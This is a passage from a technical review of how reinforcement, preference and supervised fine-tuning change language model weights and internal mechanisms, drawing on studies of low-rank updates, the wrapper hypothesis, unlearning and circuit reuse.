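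They directly compare noise with a masked copy of the pretrained weights, which keeps only the small or non-principal ones, rather than with the update itself. They plot the update's spectrum but don't report its effective rank. *The Path Not Taken* found that visible changes in real updates cluster in certain rows and columns rather than falling at random, and this clustering can concentrate a spectrum by itself. If all the changes fell in 40 rows, for example, the update's rank would be at most 40.

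### Restricting the update before training

Simplifying a finished update doesn't show whether training could have reached the same result with fewer directions from the start. In 2020, Armen Aghajanyan, Luke Zettlemoyer and Sonal Gupta tested this by measuring intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of trainable parameters needed to reach a set share of full fine-tuning's performance, such as 90%. They trained a short list of numbers and used a fixed random projection to turn it into a change to all the weights. With 200 numbers, the language model RoBERTa reached 90% of full performance at recognising paraphrases. They used supervised training, so a small number of trainable parameters can be enough outside reinforcement learning too.

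LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, freezes each weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices beside it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

W turns d_in numbers into d_out numbers, so A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns. The product BA has rank at most r, and α is a fixed scaling constant. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. Together, A and B have r(d_in + d_out) trainable parameters. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, that is 8,192 parameters at rank one, compared with 16.8 million in W.

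In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines compared LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning, tuning the learning rate for each. When they used reinforcement learning to fine-tune the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of mathematics problems, rank-1 LoRA matched the peak accuracy of full fine-tuning, within the noise of the runs. They chose Llama because Qwen's pretraining data already included material that improves its mathematics. A larger experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base gave nearly identical learning curves at all the ranks they tried. In supervised fine-tuning, however, low-rank adapters learned as well as full fine-tuning at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks.

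LoRA's performance depended heavily on the learning rate and on which matrices had adapters. Its best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning, and adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse than adapters on the MLP matrices, even with the same number of parameters.

Zhang and colleagues reached a less favourable result for LoRA with the same pretrained Qwen model and mathematics dataset. Rank-16 LoRA raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 71.2% to 75.6%, while full fine-tuning reached 78.4%. But their own method, GeoRA, reached 78.0% with the same rank. Unlike LoRA, it takes the initial values of its trainable matrices from the strongest directions of the masked weights. The low rank therefore does not explain LoRA's lower accuracy, and its starting values or learning rate are likelier reasons. In both studies, 16 directions per matrix were enough.

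### How much information the reward provides

Thinking Machines had expected rank one to be enough because a reward carries little information. If a checker marks each answer right or wrong, the reward provides at most one bit per answer, however long the answer is, whereas an example answer in SFT can provide about one bit per token. Their run on one of the mathematics sets used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, which gives at most 320,000 bits of reward. A rank-one adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, nearly ten times the number of bits.

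The formal version starts from the gradient for one answer, which is the product of two parts:

$$G = A \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)$$

Here A is the answer's advantage, not the LoRA matrix. The second part depends only on the model and the answer it wrote. Only the advantage depends on the reward function, so the gradient can't contain more information about that function than the advantage does. Even DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which trained on about 5.3 million answers, would have received at most 5.3 million bits by this count.

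The bound limits how much the model can learn about the reward, not the size or rank of the update. The second part of the gradient contains billions of numbers, most of them determined by the answer's particular wording. Full fine-tuning can therefore add a lot of irrelevant variation to the weights while the model learns very little about the reward. This would help explain why reinforcement updates look nearly random in some respects even though a tiny adapter works as well as full fine-tuning.

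Thinking Machines caution that the count may apply only to policy gradient methods. The same reasoning would give at most one bit for the label on each pair in DPO. But the answers in DPO often come from other models or people, and the model being trained may also learn from the content of those answers.

### Training 13 parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went far below the smallest LoRA. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each matrix according to

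$$W' = W + U\Sigma\left(\sum_{i} v_i P_i\right)V^\top$$

where U, Σ and V hold the strongest singular directions and values of the original matrix and the P_i are fixed random matrices. In the main experiments they kept two directions per matrix, so each P_i is only 2 by 2. Training adjusts the numbers v_i, which many matrices can share. Thirteen parameters are therefore not 13 changed weights, since each parameter can alter nearly every entry of every matrix that uses it.

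GRPO training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an already fine-tuned model, from 76% to 91% with 13 trained parameters and to 95% with 120. At 16 bits each, the 13 parameters hold 208 bits, while the rewards for the roughly 90,000 answers in training could have supplied up to 90,000 bits, so the model needed to learn very little from the rewards to reach 91%.

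The size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper also gives a starting accuracy of 88.2% on GSM8K, in a table whose baselines come from another team. Training 13 parameters added fewer than four percentage points from that starting point. Harder tests left more room for improvement. The next table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks after training on harder problems.

| Starting model | Before training (%) | About 200 parameters (%) | About 100,000 parameters (%) | All weights (%) | Share of full gain with about 200 (%) |
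|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 45.0 | 46.9 | 48.0 | 80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 53.2 | 54.6 | 55.2 | 87 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2 | 43.7 | 55.0 | 59.5 | 29 |

With 13 parameters, the 7-billion-weight instruction-tuned model scored 50.1%, achieving about two thirds of the full gain. Qwen2.5-Math-7B needed many more parameters, and was still 4.5 points short of full fine-tuning with 100,000. Llama models improved less than Qwen models, and hardly at all with fewer than five parameters.

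Morris and colleagues suggest that the models may already contain the necessary knowledge, so that fine-tuning only has to change their style, for example by making their answers longer. They also note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. If either explanation is right, the result measures how close the starting model already was to the desired behaviour. The tests also cover only mathematics.

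SFT did much worse with so few parameters, reaching 83% on GSM8K with 13 and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues argue that SFT has to absorb every detail of the example answers, whereas the reward in RL identifies the relevant ones. But the two methods also used different training answers. SFT on the model's own correct answers would show how much of the difference comes from the source of the answers, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that such data might change the outcome.

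### Agreement between DPO runs

In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) offer what looks like evidence that a DPO update has a single direction. They trained each SFT model twice with DPO, once on pairs that favour helpful answers and once with the labels swapped. They then subtracted the second set of weights from the first to get a "preference vector" for helpfulness. They made another for harmlessness and repeated the whole procedure with three random seeds.

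The vectors from different seeds were almost parallel. Their average cosine similarity was 0.998 or 0.999 in two Llama models, and 0.989 and 0.979 in Mistral-7B. Single DPO updates of the larger Llama model were equally similar. Liang and colleagues put the three vectors side by side in a matrix and found that one eigenvalue was far larger than the other two. They concluded that the vectors mainly follow a single direction in parameter space.

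The cosine similarity between updates doesn't measure their rank. The calculation treats all the model's weights as one long list, which is a single direction whatever the rank of the matrices it came from. If three runs all add the same full-rank matrix to the weights, their cosine similarity is 1, even though the update has the highest possible rank. Two updates that each change one different entry have a cosine similarity of 0, though both have rank one. The eigenvalues add no information, because three vectors of length 1 with pairwise similarities of 0.999 always give eigenvalues of 2.998, 0.001 and 0.001.

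The study shows that DPO can be highly reproducible when the data and starting weights are fixed, but PPO was less so. Single PPO updates from different seeds had similarities of 0.87 to 0.93, while the preference vectors built from them had similarities of only 0.21 to 0.26. This is probably because PPO runs with opposite goals made many of the same changes, which cancelled in the subtraction and left mostly variation between runs.

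Even with DPO, swapping the labels only partly reversed the update. Updates from opposite labels had similarities between −0.47 and −0.71, whereas an exact reversal would give −1. If the two updates are equally long, they share a component that makes up 14% to 27% of each one's squared length.

### What the rest of the update does

The experiments with restricted training are strong evidence that a small update is often enough, at least in mathematics. They don't show that ordinary training finds the same small update and adds noise to it. A sufficient update need not resemble the one that ordinary training produces. TinyLoRA's changes lie entirely within the two strongest directions of each original matrix, whereas unrestricted reinforcement fine-tuning doesn't concentrate its changes there.

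Deleting only the strongest direction would show more directly whether the rest can also produce the gain. It quite possibly can, since several weaker directions helped on their own. In that case the strongest direction would be sufficient but not necessary.

The rest of an update can also affect behaviour that the mathematics tests don't measure. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on Qwen3-8B-Base, GeoRA and full fine-tuning scored within half a point of each other on MATH-500. On an instruction-following test, full fine-tuning lowered the score from 54.3% to 50.5%, while GeoRA lowered it only to 53.7%. On a truthfulness test, full fine-tuning lowered the score by more than three points, while GeoRA barely lowered it. On three other tests, the reported scores for the fully fine-tuned model match those for the starting model to two decimal places, for both Qwen and Llama. That looks like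 a copying error, so the size of these side effects needs confirmation.

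## Fine-tuning as a wrapper: controlled experiments on synthetic tasks

A small update could erase an ability, leave it in place but unused, or add a new one beside it. Measuring the weights can't distinguish these cases, and in a model pretrained on web text nobody knows exactly which abilities were there to begin with. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, avoided this problem by using small models and artificial tasks such as counting letters. They trained an ability into the model, fine-tuned it on a new task with SFT, and then looked for the old ability inside it. They concluded that fine-tuning usually adds a small transformation, called a wrapper, that changes how the model uses its existing abilities, and rarely alters the abilities themselves.

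### A shortcut that uses the old ability

Suppose a model can count the a's in a string, and developers fine-tune it to count b's. If every training string has exactly one more b than a, the model can get every answer right by counting the a's and adding one. Jain and colleagues write this solution as g(f(x)), where f is the old capability (counting a's) and g is the wrapper (adding one). The fixed difference is a misleading cue, and testing on strings without it shows whether the model learned to count b's or only the shortcut.

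They define a model as having a capability if a linear readout from at least one layer gives the right answer for every input of the relevant kind. That layer need not be the last, so a model can have a capability that never shows in its answers. A capability is weakly relevant to the new task if it helps only through a cue like this one, and strongly relevant if it solves the task in general.

Jain and colleagues built two kinds of model. They built the first with Tracr, a library that translates a hand-written program into the weights of a transformer, so they knew exactly how the model counted a's. The second was a transformer with about 3 million weights that learned its abilities from 250-letter strings generated by a formal grammar, a set of rules for expanding symbols into letters. Each prompt specified a task, such as counting the a's among the last 40 letters, and pretraining covered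 five families of counting and lookup tasks. The team controlled whether the pretrained model could already count b's by varying how often the counting prompts asked about them.

They then fine-tuned the model for 10,000 steps on counting b's alone. The table shows the results for a fine-tuning learning rate of 10⁻⁵; pretraining used 10⁻³. All accuracies are for strings without the cue.

| Counting b's before fine-tuning (%) | Cue in the fine-tuning strings | Counting b's afterwards (%) | Counting a's afterwards (%) |
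|---|---|---|---|
| 27.1 | never | 99.8 | 10.2 |
| 27.1 | always | 0 | 17.5 |
| 99.9 | never | 100 | 97.5 |
| 99.9 | always | 19.6 | 41.2 |

Before fine-tuning, all of these models counted a's almost perfectly. The model in the second row used the shortcut, scoring 100% on strings with the cue and 0% on strings without it. More surprisingly, the model in the last row also switched to the shortcut when every training string allowed it, even though it could already count b's. When only 80% of the training strings had the cue, it kept counting b's correctly.

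### Finding the old ability again

Three of these four models seemed, from their answers alone, to have lost much or most of their ability to count a's. Jain and colleagues used several methods to check whether the ability remained.

They first trained a linear probe on the output of each of the model's six blocks. In most settings the probes could still recover the number of a's, and their accuracy varied across the blocks much as it did in the pretrained model. Accuracy dropped when the model had barely learned to count b's in pretraining and the fine-tuning learning rate was 10⁻⁵ rather than 10⁻⁶.

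They also tried to remove the wrapper by pruning. They scored each neuron by multiplying its weights by the gradient of the loss on the old task, which estimates how much that loss would fall if the neuron were deleted. After fine-tuning at the lower rate with the cue, deleting the 5 to 15 highest-scoring neurons made the model count a's again and lowered its accuracy on the new task. In a Tracr model, deleting a single weight raised accuracy on the old task by more than 60 percentage points. Some improvement would be expected because the procedure looks for deletions that help the old task. But deleting 15 neurons could hardly create the ability to count from nothing, so pruning is the most convincing of these tests.

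The third method was reverse fine-tuning, which meant training the fine-tuned model on the old task again at a lower learning rate than before. If the model had been able to count b's before fine-tuning, it could count a's again within 100 to 1,000 steps. Otherwise it needed about 3,000. A model that had learned to count b's but never a's needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. Earlier training on a's therefore gave a large advantage in the first case and a modest one in the second.

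The experiment's design partly explains this survival. A model that answers by counting a's and adding one has to keep counting a's, so a probe can find the number, as expected. Two further experiments remove the need to keep counting.

In the first, Jain and colleagues trained the model to give wrong answers when asked for the number of a's. Probes could still read the correct number, and reverse fine-tuning restored the correct answers about as quickly as before. In the second, they pretrained the model with three tokens that all meant "count", two of which appeared only in prompts about a's. They then fine-tuned the model to count b's, using only the third token. Afterwards the model failed to count a's when the prompt used that token, but it counted them perfectly with either of the other two, provided it had seen enough prompts about b's in pretraining. Switching tokens in this way resembles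 a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety training, because the model still has the ability and fine-tuning has blocked only one way of asking for it.

### Stories without twists

To test the idea on something closer to natural language, Jain and colleagues pretrained models with 91 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each story comes with an instruction that lists features such as dialogue, foreshadowing or a plot twist. They then tried to remove the ability to write twists in three ways:

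- Filtering: they fine-tuned on stories without twists.
- Randomisation: they also added the instruction to include a twist to stories that had none.
- Mix and match: they also replaced the instruction for foreshadowing with the one for a twist.

They then fine-tuned each model only on stories with twists. The control model had not been trained on any stories with twists before this stage. A fine-tuned GPT-3.5, with 92% accuracy on held-out stories, labeled each generated story as having a twist or not. The table shows the percentage labeled as having one, at the higher of two learning rates.

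| How they removed twists | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 44 | 81 | 81 | 82 |
| Filtering and randomisation | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| Filtering, mix and match | 31 | 88 | 50 | 75 |
| Control, no twists in pretraining | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

Only randomisation brought twists down to the control's level, so it gives the fairest comparison. The model recovered faster than the control, but the figures are rough. Nearly all are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on about 16 stories. If so, the sampling error is around 12 percentage points, and the difference after 30 steps is nine stories against five.

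The loss curves are better evidence because they don't depend on a few generated stories. The loss on stories with twists fell within 30 to 300 steps in the fine-tuned models, and the control never reached the same level. After fine-tuning at the lower learning rate, probes detected twists almost as well as before, and somewhat less well at the higher rate.

### When fine-tuning does alter the old ability

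*TuCo* (2025), a later paper on measuring how much fine-tuning contributes to individual responses, reports that Jain and colleagues found wrappers that usually sit in a small part of the network and that further fine-tuning easily removes. That summary leaves out the conditions, the most important of which is the learning rate. Its effect is clearest in the Tracr models, because the team could check whether each step of the original program had survived. Besides the counting program, they compiled one that sorts the letters of a string and reads off the fifth largest, then fine-tuned the resulting model to report a letter of a different rank. The table shows results for fine-tuning without a cue.

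| Learning rate | Accuracy on counting b's (%) | Old counting step | Accuracy on the new rank (%) | Old sorting step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | 100 | damaged | 99 | damaged |
| 10⁻² | 99 | kept | 53 | damaged |
| 10⁻³ | 27 | kept | 29 | damaged |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29 | kept | 91 | kept |

At the highest learning rate, the model learned both new tasks almost perfectly, but fine-tuning damaged the old programs, and reverse fine-tuning didn't restore the ability to count a's. At 10⁻², the counting model attended to both a's and b's, so it had learned something new alongside the old ability. The sorting model fits the wrapper account only at 10⁻⁴, where it kept the sorting step and changed which position it read. At the two middle rates, fine-tuning damaged the sorting step without producing a good replacement.

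A close match between the old and new tasks also protects the old ability, because a model that can already do the new task has less to change. Jain and colleagues pretrained two models on the same mix, in which 10% of the counting prompts were about b's. The model trained for 200,000 steps counted b's with 99.9% accuracy, and the one trained for 50,000 steps with 15.8%. They then fine-tuned both on b's without the cue, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. Afterwards, accuracy on a's was 85% in the model with longer pretraining and 11% in the other.

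The length of fine-tuning also matters. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained a transformer with 12.6 million weights on a grammar in which every symbol has several interchangeable expansions, much like synonyms. They then fine-tuned it on strings that used only half of the expansions. The model soon stopped producing the other half, but when those expansions appeared earlier in a string, it still interpreted them correctly and used them to predict what came next. It lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

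The two kinds of forgetting depend differently on the learning rate. Cutting the rate to a third made the change in behaviour take three times as long and the loss of the internal representation nine times as long. This would be expected if steps in a consistent direction drive the change in behaviour and random steps drive the loss of the representation. Random steps mostly cancel, so t steps of size η move a weight by about η√t instead of ηt. The number of steps needed to move a given distance therefore grows as 1/η² instead of 1/η.

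Luo and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the loss so that it stopped lowering the probability of tokens that were already very improbable. The representations still decayed on the same schedule, so continued suppression was not the cause. Pulling the weights back towards their pretrained values delayed or prevented the decay, and weight decay could speed it up.

### What would count against a wrapper

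The wrapper account claims that the old computation f survives and that the change g is small and confined to a few places. Either claim can fail without the other. It would count against survival if probes read the old answer no better than in a comparable model that never had the ability, no small intervention brought the behaviour back, and retraining was no faster than in that comparable model. The Tracr counting model trained at the highest learning rate comes close to meeting these conditions, since its program was damaged and the old behaviour was not revived.

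The second claim would be false if f remained intact but undoing the change required altering a large part of the network. Jain and colleagues often found the wrapper in particular neurons or layers in the second half of the model. DPO's change to GPT-2 is instead an offset spread over many layers. This change can leave an old representation intact without being a wrapper in this narrow sense.

A model can also learn something that no wrapper around the old ability could provide. Without the cue, the number of a's doesn't determine the number of b's, so the model that went from 27.1% to 99.8% on b's can't have done so by transforming its count of a's, though it might have reused a more general counting procedure. But if researchers can choose f after seeing the result, they can describe almost any new skill as a wrapper around something, so the hypothesis is testable only if they specify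 the old ability and the permitted size of the change in advance.

*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that fine-tuning an idealised two-layer network can add a feature absent from pretraining while leaving the old features intact. Finding that an old ability survived fine-tuning therefore doesn't rule out that the model also learned something new.

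### Whether probes show what the model uses

A probe may pick up information that plays no part in the model's answers. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that networks can encode linguistic properties of a sentence even when their task doesn't need them, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that such information may be left over from earlier processing. This is a particular problem for Jain and colleagues because they define a capability as something a linear readout can recover, which would include leftover information.

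They reply that they combined probing with pruning, attention maps and reverse fine-tuning because every tool has its pitfalls. Pruning answers the objection best, since it changes what the model does. Luo and colleagues add a test that needs no probe or retraining. Their model's predictions depended on interpreting the deleted expansions correctly, so the model was still using that information long after it had stopped producing the expansions.

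### Whether fast relearning shows an intact ability

A model may relearn a task quickly because its weights are a good starting point, even if the original ability is gone. *Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) trained speech recognition models on one language and then switched them abruptly to another. A model switched from German to French soon predicted German transcripts no better than it would have from scrambled audio. But it later relearned German in 14.3% fewer steps than a model trained only on French needed to learn it, and in 12.8% fewer than one switched from English to French. The last comparison shows that the advantage came mostly from having learned German, rather than from having learned any earlier language.

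The surviving traces, though, were mainly in the earliest layers, which process basic features of sound, and did not amount to an ability to recognise German. Swapping those layers with a French-only model's shrank the advantage the most. Somewhat faster relearning can therefore come from useful fragments rather than an intact ability. Jain and colleagues partly guard against this, because their comparison model could already count b's and so also had a good starting point. Their larger speed-ups are hard to explain by fragments alone, but fragments might be enough to explain the drop from 4,500 steps to 3,000.

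The reverse error is also possible, because a model can be slow to relearn something it still represents. When Luo and colleagues resumed training on the full grammar, relearning took longer after more fine-tuning. This slowdown began while probes could still read the deleted expansions almost perfectly, because training first had to undo the suppression. The lowest-level rules always took longer to relearn than to learn from random weights. These relearning times come from a single run.

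Research on unlearning, which tries to remove specific knowledge from a model, helps distinguish between the explanations. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) trained a new, randomly initialised network to imitate an unlearned model. The copy behaved the same way but relearned the removed material much more slowly, so the original's faster relearning depended on something left in its weights. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained unlearned models on some of the removed facts and tested them on others that could not be guessed from the first set. Accuracy returned to 88% of its original level. The models must have retained the tested facts, because a good starting point can't supply facts that are missing from the retraining data.

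*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that recovery depends more on whether the retraining text has the same structure as the removed text than on whether it has the same topic. Reverse fine-tuning uses examples in exactly the old format, so part of its speed may come from restoring that format.

### From small models to larger ones

Jain and colleagues used tiny models, and counting letters has a single exact answer, unlike most of what language models do. The researchers acknowledge that capabilities in larger models won't fit their definition so neatly. Luo and colleagues found a similar separation in a transformer pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned only on English. It stopped writing French well before step 100, but its internal representation of French deteriorated only after step 100. If they reintroduced French before step 100, the model recovered it immediately.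 The same pattern appeared only in some cases in Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, fine-tuned to prefer one code format over others. Studies of circuits in natural language models test the wrapper idea at a larger scale.

### What carries over to preference and reinforcement fine-tuning

All of these experiments used supervised training. Luo and colleagues' scaling rule suggests that reinforcement fine-tuning should preserve old representations at least as well. Their main learning rate was 10⁻⁴. At 10⁻⁶, a common rate for reinforcement fine-tuning, the same random drift would take 10,000 times as many steps, far more than the few thousand steps of a long training run. This is a rough extrapolation from a very small model, and Luo and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work.

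It is less clear whether reinforcement fine-tuning adds only a wrapper. SFT can use example answers to teach a model something it never does on its own, whereas reinforcement can only strengthen answers that the model sometimes produces. Even so, *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports a case in which reinforcement went beyond the model's existing abilities. After SFT had taught a model the component skills of a task, reinforcement training on the combined task made it better than the SFT model, even when both had 512 attempts at each problem. If the SFT model had merely been unlikely to find the right answer, it should have caught up with that many attempts. It did catch up when SFT had already covered the combined task. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes sets of artificial programming problems designed to test whether reinforcement can teach a procedure that the base model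 lacks. Such tests compare only answers, so researchers would need to probe and prune these models, as Jain and colleagues did theirs, to find out whether the component skills survive unchanged inside the new one.

DPO also differs from SFT in that it trains against rejected answers. The closest of these experiments to that trained a model to miscount a's, and the correct count could still be read from the model. But that model learned from example answers, so we need tests on DPO-trained models to know whether DPO also leaves the suppressed ability intact.

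## Reuse of existing circuits in entity tracking and reasoning models

Unlike in the purpose-built models of Jain and colleagues, researchers studying a language model of practical size first have to find the circuit, meaning the components and connections that produce a behaviour. They can then check whether the fine-tuned model still uses it. In models of up to 32 billion weights, most studies find that reinforcement fine-tuning relies heavily on what the base model already has. The evidence on supervised fine-tuning is more mixed, and some of the methods can make an old mechanism look new.

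### Entity tracking in Llama-7B

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied how the pretrained model Llama-7B tracks which object is in which box. Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F", and so on) and ends with "Box F contains the", which the model should complete with "apple". The list names the object before the box, but the final sentence names the box first, so the model can't answer by copying a matching phrase from the list.

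"Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms: A Case Study on Entity Tracking" compares Llama-7B with three models made from it by supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Two of these, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, were fine-tuned only on arithmetic, yet they tracked the contents of boxes with 82% accuracy, compared with 66% for Llama-7B.

To find the circuit, Prakash and colleagues used path patching, which replaces only the signal that one component passes to another:

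1. They paired each prompt with a noise prompt that had random objects, labels and question.
2. They replaced each attention head's direct effect on the output with its effect in the noise prompt, and kept the heads that lowered the probability of the right object most.
3. They repeated this one step further back, looking for the heads that most affected the ones already found, until they had 90 heads in four groups.
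4. They dropped the heads that contributed less than 1% to performance, which left 72 of the model's 1,024.

They then replaced the output of each head outside this set of 72 with its average. With the MLPs still in place, the 72 heads were as accurate as the whole model. The table shows how the same heads performed in the fine-tuned models.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Whole model (%) | The 72 heads alone (%) |
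|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66 | 66 |
| Vicuna-7B | user conversations | 67 | 65 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 82 | 73 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 82 | 72 |

Random sets of heads scored almost zero. Prakash and colleagues stress that the original circuit recovers at least 88% of each fine-tuned model's accuracy, but the base model already had most of that accuracy. The original circuit accounts for only seven of the 16 points that Goat-7B gained. When they searched for circuits from scratch in the two arithmetic models, they found 175 heads in each, roughly the original set plus about a hundred more, which is a larger change than a thin wrapper would need.

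Moving activations between prompts showed what the heads do. When the answer to one prompt was the third object in its list, copying the output of certain heads into the model's run on another prompt made it name the third object there, whichever box the question mentioned. These heads therefore carry the object's position, and the last group of heads uses that position to retrieve the object. Each group had the same function in all four models, and the extra heads in Goat-7B and FLoat-7B had the same functions as the original ones.

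Finally, they ran Llama-7B and a fine-tuned model on the same prompt and copied the output of one group of heads from the fine-tuned model into Llama-7B. Copying the fetching heads raised Llama-7B to the fine-tuned model's full accuracy, and copying the heads that pass on the position also helped considerably, so the two models must still encode this information in compatible ways. The paper's conclusion that fine-tuning mainly improved the fetching step is less certain, because fetching comes last and the output of those heads already includes any improvement made earlier in the circuit.

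Prakash and colleagues caution that they studied only one task and three fine-tuned models. The later work covered here extends or disputes their account but does not replicate it. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) examines how retrieval by position fails as a prompt lists more groups of items, and proposes two other mechanisms that models use alongside it. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, object that Llama-7B could already do the box task fairly well before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a model with 1.4 billion weights on mathematics problems that it initially got wrong, and found that the connections in its circuits changed two to three times as much as the components. They conclude that fine-tuning forms new circuits.

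That is plausible, since there may be no working mechanism to enhance when a model fails at a task. But the comparison between connections and components is weak evidence for it. Wang and colleagues define a circuit as the 5% of connections with the highest scores. A component stays in the circuit as long as it keeps one connection, so it could lose nine of its ten connections and still count as unchanged.

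### Backtracking in a distilled model

Reasoning models write out long workings before they answer and often backtrack, breaking off with a word such as "Wait" to try another approach. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) investigates where this behavior comes from in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. DeepSeek trained this model from the pretrained base model Llama-3.1-8B by distillation, meaning SFT on the answers of its larger R1 model, with no reinforcement stage.

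Ward and colleagues had the reasoning model work through 300 prompts and ran both models on the resulting texts. For each model, they averaged the layer-10 activations from 13 to 8 tokens before the points where the reasoning model backtracked, which was usually around the start of the preceding sentence. They then subtracted the average activation over the texts as a whole. This gave one steering direction per model, and the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

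Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model's activations made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, with about the same effect as adding the reasoning model's own direction. Neither direction had this effect on the base model. Fine-tuning thus seems to have taught the model a new response to a signal it already represented. The direction has no significant positive projection onto "wait" at the output, so it doesn't raise that word's probability directly.

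It is unclear what the signal represents. The base model was processing text that the reasoning model had written, and any good predictor of text might represent something like "this step looks doubtful", which would be useful well beyond reasoning. Ward and colleagues also suspect that the direction represents a more abstract concept. It is active through much of the text, often with no backtracking afterwards, and the model sometimes backtracks without it. They describe their result as an existence proof from a single model, with the rest of the mechanism still unknown.

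### Steering base models with a reasoning model's timing

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used nine pairs of base and reasoning models to test how much of a reasoning model's advantage comes from using existing abilities at the right moment. Four of the reasoning models, the Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) series, were pretrained models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. Four others were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the ninth, QwQ-32B, was trained with both SFT and reinforcement learning.

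They first trained a sparse autoencoder on each reasoning model's activations. This small network rewrites activations as combinations of a few entries from a learned dictionary. The dictionaries had only 5 to 15 entries, so each entry represented a broad type of reasoning step, such as checking a result. For each type, they trained a steering direction that makes the base model more likely to predict the reasoning model's next token where their predictions differ.

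The base model then wrote the answers. Whenever the two models disagreed on the next token, the autoencoder identified the type of step from the reasoning model's activations, and Venhoff and colleagues added the matching direction to the base model's activations. The table gives the results on MATH-500.

| Reasoning model | Training | Base (%) | Steered base (%) | Reasoning model (%) | Gap recovered (%) | Tokens steered (%) |
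|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | reinforcement | 27.3 | 36.2 | 36.6 | 95 | 5.9 |
| ORZ-1.5B | reinforcement | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 83 | 4.9 |
| ORZ-7B | reinforcement | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 50 | 5.9 |
| ORZ-32B | reinforcement | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60 | 12.2 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | distillation | 66.5 | 68.1 | 93.4 | 6 | 12.0 |
| R1-Distill-8B | distillation | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 | 1 | 12.5 |
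| R1-Distill-14B | distillation | 63.4 | 69.5 | 97.0 | 18 | 12.9 |
| R1-Distill-32B | distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15 | 23.4 |
| QwQ-32B | both | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14 | 22.7 |

Across three mathematics tests, steering recovered about 76% of the gap for the reinforcement-trained models and 20% for QwQ-32B. The paper reports 11% for the distilled models, though its figures for the three tests average about 8%. The fairest comparison is between the three 32-billion-weight models, which share a base model and reach similar scores. On MATH-500, steering recovered 60% of the gap for the model trained only by reinforcement, about four times as much as for the other two.

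Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement mainly teaches a model when to use its existing reasoning methods, while distillation teaches new ones. Their controls show that the choice of steering direction matters. In the two reinforcement pairs they tested, steering the base model in random directions of the same size made it perform worse than not steering it, and choosing the type of step at random cut the recovered share from about 77% to 20–28%.

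The claim that base models "know how to reason" is stronger than the evidence supports. The reasoning model has to run throughout to determine where to steer the base model and in which direction. The steering directions were also fitted to the reasoning model's tokens, so the steered model has had a little training, like a model with a rank-one weight update. For the distilled models, Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their method may have failed to find the right directions.

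Some of the difference between base and reasoning models may also have little to do with reasoning. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an already fine-tuned model, on mathematics, and compared 13 checkpoints with a single sparse autoencoder. The features that grew most represented arithmetic operators, mathematical formatting and breaks between steps.

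Adding those entries to the starting model's activations raised its accuracy from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the reinforcement-trained model's 17.5%. But this score required answers in a set format, and accuracy changed much less when the grader ignored the format. Most of the early gain therefore came from formatting answers correctly. Venhoff and colleagues graded answers with a language model, which should reduce this problem.

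Another 2,000 training steps did improve the reasoning itself, raising accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% when answer format was ignored. Du and colleagues also found a set of features that the model needs for arithmetic, but adding them to the starting model as a fixed direction recovered little of the gain. The model apparently has to compute these features anew as it works through a problem.

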